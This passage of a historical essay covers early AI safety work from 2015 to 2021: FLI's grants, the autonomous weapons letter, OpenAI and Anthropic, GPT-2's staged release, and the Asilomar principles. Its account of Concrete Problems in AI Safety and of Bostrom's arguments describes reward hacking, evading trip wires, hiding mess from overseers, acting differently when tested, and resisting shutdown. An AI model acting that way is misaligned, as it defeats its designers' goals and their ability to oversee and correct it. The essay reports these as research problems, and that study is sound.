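The letter came with a longer document, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Daniel Dewey was the FHI researcher mentioned earlier, and people who had attended the conference contributed to the text. Its first half deals with short-term problems, including which jobs machines will take over, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and how surveillance affects privacy. It then divides the technical work into four parts, most of them with a question an engineer might ask:

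| Part | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that an operating system's core will not crash | Proving that an AI stays safe after rewriting itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that makes its own mess | An AI that has to learn human values |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | Confining an AI that may itself be the attacker |
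| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | An AI that does not resist shutdown |

The difference between verification and validity matters most. To verify a system is to prove a theorem of the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behavior satisfies ψ

where φ lists what the designers assume about the world and ψ lists what they require of the machine. A perfectly correct proof can still fail people in two ways. The assumptions may be false, as when a car that is provably safe on dry roads meets ice. Or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. They could not have caught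 this mistake by proving more theorems, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

The second half of the document applies the same headings to systems that match or surpass people at most mental tasks. It treats MIRI's Löbian obstacle as a problem in verification and Bostrom's machine that resists its overseers as a problem in control. This cleverly presents the worries of two small institutes as harder versions of problems engineers already had, in vocabulary they already used. But the document passes fairly quickly over the difference between the two kinds of problem. A vacuum cleaner with a bad objective makes a mess, and it would become dangerous only if it could plan around its owners. The document relies on the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro for that step, and reports them with the phrase "it has been argued".

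Russell and his co-authors argued that a "non-negligible" chance of building such machines was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. To show that confident dismissals can be wrong, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Some AI researchers had promised too much too soon, but their record does not make the probability negligible. A more serious weakness of the insurance analogy is that a policy pays out after any fire, whereas early research helps only if it fits the machines that engineers eventually build, and Littman doubted that it would.

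The document mostly raises questions about government policy, including which policies are worth studying. It suggests criteria for judging them, such as whether they could be enforced and whether they would stifle useful technology. It mentions the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for an American Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. Even so, some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the document "vigorously" rejects.

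### Musk's ten million dollars

Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that Musk gave the letter as his reason, saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed. The gift was about six times what MIRI had raised from all its donors in a year.

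FLI opened applications on 22 January and asked for first proposals by 1 March. It offered grants for up to three years and expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest going to law, ethics, economics and education. Outside experts reviewed the proposals. FLI wanted work that was too speculative or too long-term for ordinary funders, and warned that good candidates for its grants would generally not suit the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research in computing.

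Almost 300 teams applied. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. Three projects tried to get machines to learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, worked on systems that detect when they encounter something their designers did not anticipate. MIRI and a new Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy also won grants. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later rounds.

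Musk's money could not have paid for all of this. Only $6 million was available for the round, at $2 million a year for three years, so a one-year project used up money in the first year and left the later years' share unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff read the proposals, with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that FLI would otherwise have to reject good ones. The staff also helped spread some of the shorter budgets over more years.

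Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes an awkward relationship with FLI, which was both a partner in choosing projects and an organisation asking for money, and so had a reason to make the applications look good. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than it had expected from FLI's estimate of how many were of high quality. FLI also told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals, perhaps because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork. Open Philanthropy thought this might help to explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. If so, it was a serious mistake, because deep learning was the technology that safety researchers would soon most need to understand.

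The field was still small, and its members often knew one another. Russell had helped to organise the conference and write the research agenda, and then won a grant. Dewey had also worked on the agenda, and he helped FLI run the competition. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's ties, and the outside reviewers offered some protection against favouritism, but a newcomer might reasonably have wondered how open the competition was.

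It also listed regulation among the risks of the grant, because it thought more attention to AI safety might lead governments to pass counterproductive rules. On balance, though, it expected work of this kind to make such rules less likely. This was part of the reason the funder, which later became the field's largest, paid for the research.

### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results about a year and a half after the projects began. It was not an independent audit, since Dewey had by then become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk and supplied many of the judgements, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Even so, the update makes fairly modest claims for the grant.

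By FLI's count, the program had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including workshops that grant holders only attended. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the six projects on policy and strategy, and probably would not have funded any of them directly. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in these ratings.

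The effect of Open Philanthropy's own $1,186,000 was even harder to determine. About eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But without the extra money, FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway and given every grantee less. Amodei's influence is easier to trace. He argued for eleven proposals in the first round, ten advanced, and four of those eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that these would probably have failed in the first round without him.

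In the review, Open Philanthropy also said it had become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to win a grant, then carry on as before. This casts doubt on the count of papers, because a list of publications does not show which ones were produced this way. The size of the grants made the problem more likely. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy believed would not cover even one graduate student. A professor with that budget could add a safety question to an existing project much more easily than start a new one.

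The open letter had the clearest effect on government. Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at the NSF, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. The letter thus helped to shape a call from an agency that FLI had told applicants not to expect much from. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over public funders than it had supposed. It could not tell whether the grant competition had also influenced the NSF call. It suspected a link to a program on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

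Open Philanthropy also could not establish how much the grants had contributed to the field's growth, or to the more accurate and sympathetic press coverage it thought it had noticed. Musk's gift, the letter, Bostrom's book and rapid progress in deep learning had all come within about a year. Since the competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy's contribution, it thought its own money had probably added little to these wider benefits.

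### The letter against autonomous weapons

FLI helped to organise a second open letter, which Toby Walsh, who later ran the 2017 survey of AI researchers, and Russell presented on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a much more definite demand than the first letter's. They defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make every targeting decision.

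The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued mainly that autonomous weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need rare and expensive materials. It warned that once one major power developed them, others would follow, mass production would lower the price, and the weapons would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market, becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories also appealed to their colleagues' self-interest, since a public backlash against AI weapons could damage the rest of the field. They pointed to chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

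According to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed by the time of the announcement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, counted 3,037 researchers by January 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names Hawking, Musk, LeCun, Horvitz, DeepMind's team and the linguist Noam Chomsky among the signatories. Researchers were easier to unite on these weapons than on superintelligence because the weapons required no great leap in technology. The signatories expected them to be feasible "within years, not decades".

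But only months before, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a treaty, whether anyone could enforce a ban, and what would count as "meaningful human control". The letter did not answer these questions, and its argument that autonomous weapons would be cheap makes enforcement look harder. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software.

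Autonomous weapons were on the international agenda before the letter appeared. In 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, had agreed to discuss them. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was supposed to "help move the UN talks along".

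They moved slowly. All parties to the convention must agree, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to consider what an agreement might contain. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Before the review conference that November, campaigners used Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to ask for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

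The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Governments will spend two more years developing an "instrument" and will decide later whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the parties had never before agreed to draft anything, but they took more than ten years to get that far, and armies did not wait for them. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target.

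In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Supporters of a ban could therefore try to write a treaty outside the convention. Opponents of landmines did so in the 1990s, and most of the world's countries joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

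## New research organisations and a shared research agenda, 2015 to 2021

FLI's 2015 grants were too small to fund a laboratory. Over the next six years, donors and companies put much more money into four new organisations: OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Partnership on AI, and Anthropic. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic meant to build the most advanced systems as well as study their dangers, and people worried about AI have argued ever since about whether that was wise.

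### A rival to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which already owned DeepMind, to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, according to the text in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's later restructuring.

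OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Sutskever left Google to direct its research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others committed $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI, although OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to produce a financial return.

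OpenAI's founders planned to encourage their researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. This openness was partly a safeguard against one project pulling far ahead of the rest, which Bostrom had feared, but sharing the technology also makes a powerful system easier for careless or malicious people to obtain. In the original announcement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

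### Five problems and a cleaning robot

AI safety still lacked a list of problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could start work on. In June 2016, six people from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper covered accidents, meaning cases where a system does something harmful and unexpected instead of the task its designer had in mind. Paul Christiano, one of the six, had an FLI grant.

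Many of Amodei and colleagues' examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The reward is meant to represent what the designer wants. An accident can happen because the designer chose the wrong reward, because the right one is impractical to check often, or because the program learns badly even though the reward is right. The researchers illustrated these failures with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

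Suppose the robot earns its reward by moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Unless its reward depends on the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. This is a *negative side effect*. Designers cannot list everything a robot might damage, so they might try a general penalty for changing things:

penalty = d(s_i, s_0)

Here d is the distance between the present state of the room, s_i, and its state at the start, s_0. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop. Designers could instead penalise the robot for influencing its surroundings. One standard measure of influence depends on how precisely an agent can control what happens next, but a button that cuts off the power to a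 million homes then counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because a busy cleaner normally uses more of them, can pour bleach down the drain. Real programs had already done similar things. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit for keeping time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues suggested ten partial remedies, including a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that alerts the designers when a program exploits it. They admitted that a sufficiently capable program might recognise the trap and avoid it.

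*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when proper supervision takes too long to do often. The best test of the cleaning robot's work might be how happy its owner would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. The robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and still work out that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. One approach is to give it the true reward only occasionally and let it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward. The robot would then gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug, because the lack of visible dirt would no longer match the true reward.

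A learning robot also has to try things whose results it cannot foresee, and doing this without causing serious harm is called *safe exploration*. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can let it practise in a simulation, or give it freedom only where mistakes are reversible, as with a small drone flying high above the ground. They can also write rules against particular disasters, which works when they know all of them in advance, but nobody could list them all for a program that runs a power grid.

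The last problem, *distributional shift*, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. It may also be just as confident as before. Suppose that situations x came up with probability p₀(x) in training and come up with probability p*(x) in use, and that the right response to each situation has not changed. Designers can then correct for the shift by giving each training example the weight

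p*(x) / p₀(x)

so that situations which are now more common count for more. If the two sets of conditions are very different, though, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. Designers also cannot test the assumption that the right responses have stayed the same, so the method may fail without warning.

Bostrom's paperclip machine fails in some of the same ways as this robot, but Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments a graduate student could run. To study side effects, researchers could put vases in random places in a simulated room and see whether a program learns to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, they could show a program its reward in only 10% of training episodes and measure how much more slowly it learns. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did something similar with human supervisors, training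 a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better.

Amodei and colleagues left out most of what made Bostrom's argument frightening. They thought talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and said only that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge. They did not discuss an intelligence explosion, or a machine that cooperates until it is strong enough not to, though the remark about trip wires comes closest. A researcher could therefore work on all five problems without believing that AI might kill everyone, which probably helped the agenda to spread. But a method that stops a robot from breaking vases may not work on a system that knows when people are testing it, which was the case Bostrom worried about most.

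*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a "landmark paper". It also describes a set of small simulated worlds for safety tests, including one where a program should avoid a change it cannot undo. Later researchers found the paper's list of five problems too narrow. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a survey by Hendrycks and others in 2022 added the monitoring of AI systems and the safety of their wider surroundings, including threats such as cyberattacks that AI makes easier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five with real cases and concludes that the technical vocabulary captures only part of what goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the step of the design process that failed, which makes it easy to overlook who bought a system, who used it and whether anyone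 could complain.

### A university centre and an industry forum

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley on 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, which was as much as 18 average FLI projects. The Leverhulme Trust and FLI added further grants, and Russell had partners at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, according to TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy explained in *UC berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016) that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

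The centre worked mainly on value alignment, using the approach Russell later set out in *Human Compatible*. People disagree about values, as Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* pointed out, so a robot that learns values by watching everyone also needs a way to choose between them.

A month later, on 28 September, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that they would fund. They wanted it to develop best practices and improve public understanding of AI, according to TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Suleyman and Horvitz, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, were the first co-chairs, as Conn reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016).

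The founders said the Partnership would not lobby governments, at least for the moment, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 the Partnership had more than 100 members, including universities and charities. It could bring competitors together but had no power to compel them to act.

### The Charter and GPT-2

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. Because it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions, it also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success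 within two years.

Few companies have promised, as OpenAI did, to concede a race to a rival. But OpenAI would itself decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, and no outsider could enforce the promise. OpenAI also wrote that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published, and it acted on that expectation ten months later.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or internal weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people could use such programs to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse cheaply. It published only a much smaller version, which it called an experiment, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It also suggested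 that governments begin measuring AI progress systematically.

| 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model without giving a release date |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a model agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

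OpenAI first announced that it was withholding the model and moved to a "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review noted. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that the pauses between stages gave people time to weigh the risks and benefits of each model size before the next one came out.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had already complained that OpenAI showed the full model to a few journalists before researchers could study it, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. It said OpenAI had listed possible dangers without really assessing them. EFF also rejected the company's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. It argued that no manufacturer could fix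 society's weakness for fake news, and that secrecy would leave people less prepared when someone else built the same thing. Others suspected a publicity stunt. A former OpenAI intern discussed that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but was still "pretty shocked" by how well the program wrote. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never been so dependent on social media for the truth.

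OpenAI and its partners learned something from the delay. By August, researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better machine-written samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the program to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not good enough to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, and the detector correctly classified 95% of both human and machine posts, then among a million posts it would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500. About five of every six flagged posts would come from people.

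OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. One reason was that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already available. But if a company takes small enough steps, each new model will look little more dangerous than the last, even if the total increase in danger is large. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding could mean that the precaution worked, that the danger was never serious, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, chose the second explanation, calling the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He nevertheless credited that fear with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its strategy of releasing AI step by step so that society can adapt.

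The episode made a company's decision about its own software a matter of public debate. The Partnership on AI began a project on publication norms with OpenAI's help, and in June 2019 OpenAI's policy director testified in Congress about synthetic media. But the method works only if the later stages stay secret. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, someone leaked the full model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

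### Anthropic and the race

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Jack Clark, who had all helped to announce GPT-2, left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021 with Olah and several other former colleagues. Tallinn, who had already paid for much of the field, led its first funding round of $124 million. The founders wanted to make reliable AI systems that people could understand and steer, and planned to do the research on large models they had built themselves.

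Many safety advocates think that OpenAI and then Anthropic sped up the race their founders feared. A new laboratory competes with the others for staff and investors, gives them a rival, and shows them what works. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip-maker Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Amodei and colleagues had noted that one of their ideas for oversight would probably be useful even to people who didn't care about safety. OpenAI later used a method developed from the backflip method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

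The founders' first reply is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, as Altman wrote to Musk. Google had released its own powerful language model, BERT, a few months before GPT-2, so OpenAI was not the only company working on them. Nvidia's quick success also shows that others had the skill and the computers, although Nvidia was enlarging OpenAI's design. The founders' second reply is that only companies at the frontier have influence. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

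By 2026 OpenAI was clearly in a race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, put Anthropic's valuation that April at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI's, and noted that Altman's new principles did not mention stepping aside for a safer rival. The Charter, which contained that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he named no trigger, whereas the Charter had suggested one.

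OpenAI's legal statement of its mission changed too. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, the company said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to be free of any need for financial return, according to Fortune (2026). Willison found in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026) that by 2024 the statement was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and no longer mentioned safety. A company can remove the word and keep its safety researchers, but Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, warned in an interview with Fortune that it would now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

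A dispute with the American military tested how much influence a frontier company has. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. A small institute could not have refused, because it would have had nothing the military wanted. But the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 28 February OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic could limit the use of its own technology, but the government could turn to a competitor whose founders had also started out worried about AI.

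The promises the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 better support the founders' reply, because only companies building such systems could make those promises. Nobody can say how much later the systems would have arrived without OpenAI.

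## The Asilomar principles and the spread of AI principles, 2017 to 2021

OpenAI's Charter applied only to OpenAI, which could abandon it at any time. Fifteen months before the Charter appeared, FLI had published the Asilomar principles, a list meant for the whole field to sign. By the end of 2021, the EU's expert advisers, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had also adopted lists of principles, but these left out most of the long-term risks that worried FLI.

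FLI drew up its list at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where it held a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting from 5 to 8 January 2017. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the investor Alexander Tamas and a brain-research centre. More than 100 people came, many of them directly from a workshop for FLI's grant winners. Sceptics such as Ng, Etzioni and LeCun attended, as did Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who studied the social effects of AI already in use. The organisers again gave superintelligence one afternoon, after sessions on jobs and on human-level AI, and again asked participants not to report who had said what.

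Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended, described the conference as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One speaker described a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. The blogger thought the conference had persuaded everyone that everyone else valued alignment research, whether or not they did.

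### Agreement by survey

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes how the principles were developed. FLI's staff read existing reports on AI, listed the opinions they found about how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They sent the drafts to participants before the meeting and revised them heavily based on the replies. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, adding some principles and writing alternative versions of others. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

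With a threshold of 90%, eleven objectors in a room of 100 can block a sentence. The easiest way to win them over is to make the sentence vaguer, so the survey shows that people could accept a wording, but not what they would give up for it. The blogger called most of the drafts "generic platitudes", but the discussion still wasn't calm. Some of his friends rolled their eyes, and he heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows.

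### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the principles in three groups. Five concern research, and one of these calls on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen fall under "ethics and values" and cover topics including safety, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern "longer-term issues", and four of these contain most of what was distinctive about the list.

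*Capability caution* (principle 19) holds that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the sentence but thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and so drew attention away from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. The wording is one-sided, because it warns against assuming that AI will stall but not against assuming that it will soon surpass us. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy defended it by analogy with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. If the worst never comes, he said, we will still be in great shape. That is true only if preparing takes little away from other problems, and Weld's objection was that the principle drew attention away from them.

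Under *risks* (principle 21), planning and mitigation must be "commensurate with their expected impact", especially for catastrophic or existential risks. In the usual sense of the term,

expected impact = probability × size of the harm

In 2017 about 7.5 billion people were alive. The expected loss would be 7.5 million lives for someone who put the chance of AI killing everyone at one in a thousand, but only seven or eight for someone who put it at one in a billion. Both could sign the principle, though it would commit the first to an enormous programme and the second to very little. The principle is still important because many prominent AI researchers signed it, and it treats extinction, which the 2015 open letter had left out, as something to plan for.

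*Recursive self-improvement* (principle 22) concerns systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly make them better or more numerous. This is the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. Under the principle, these systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". "Must" is stronger than the "should" used in most of the list, but the participants did not describe the measures, say who would impose them, or propose that such systems not be built.

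The *common good* principle (23) closely follows Bostrom's wording in *Superintelligence*. It holds that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle presupposes that developing superintelligence is permissible, but in 2025 FLI launched a statement calling for a ban on its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

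Critics objected within weeks. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017), Hibbard pointed out that the principles call for explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. He argued that the effects of advanced systems might be too subtle for anyone to notice, so the public would need to know what such systems were for and how they worked. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) welcomed the sentiments but called them "Motherhood and Apple Pie", though Maynard had himself attended the conference.

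About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people have signed. The first signatories included Hassabis, Bengio, Hawking and Musk.

### The other Asilomar

On 24 February 1975, some 150 people met at the same venue to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). Biologists hoped to use altered bacteria to make drugs such as insulin, but feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. They had already declared a moratorium in 1974.

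At Asilomar the scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with containment that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and often also required bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out some experiments for the time being, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made these recommendations conditions of its grants.

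People in AI safety knew this story well. Katja Grace had written a case study of it for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). But the comparison makes the 2017 conference look more consequential than it was. The biologists had stopped work before they met and agreed on rules for particular experiments, whereas nobody at the 2017 conference stopped any research. The biologists also had a funder who could enforce their advice. In 2017 much of the leading AI research took place inside companies that needed no public grants, and no agency was ready to adopt the principles.

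The two meetings also differed in scope. One of the few non-scientists at the 1975 meeting brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. He recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they broadly agreed the meeting had succeeded "only because the organizers had deliberately narrowed the questions" to safety. FLI instead put privacy, prosperity, weapons and superintelligence on a single list. This brought in more signatories, but no laboratory could have used the list to decide whether to run an experiment.

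The parallels that do hold between the 1975 and 2017 meetings are not entirely reassuring. In 1975 the agenda was set by the researchers whom the guidelines would govern, as Stilgoe noted in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, and the same was largely true in 2017. Commercial interests were present in 1975 too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes in genetic engineering at the time. An essay for the fiftieth anniversary, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

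The lesson for AI is also open to dispute. Biologists have since carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. A sceptic can conclude that the experts worried too much, but a defender of their caution can reply that it delayed work in a few areas by a few years, and that nobody could have known in 1975 that it was unnecessary.

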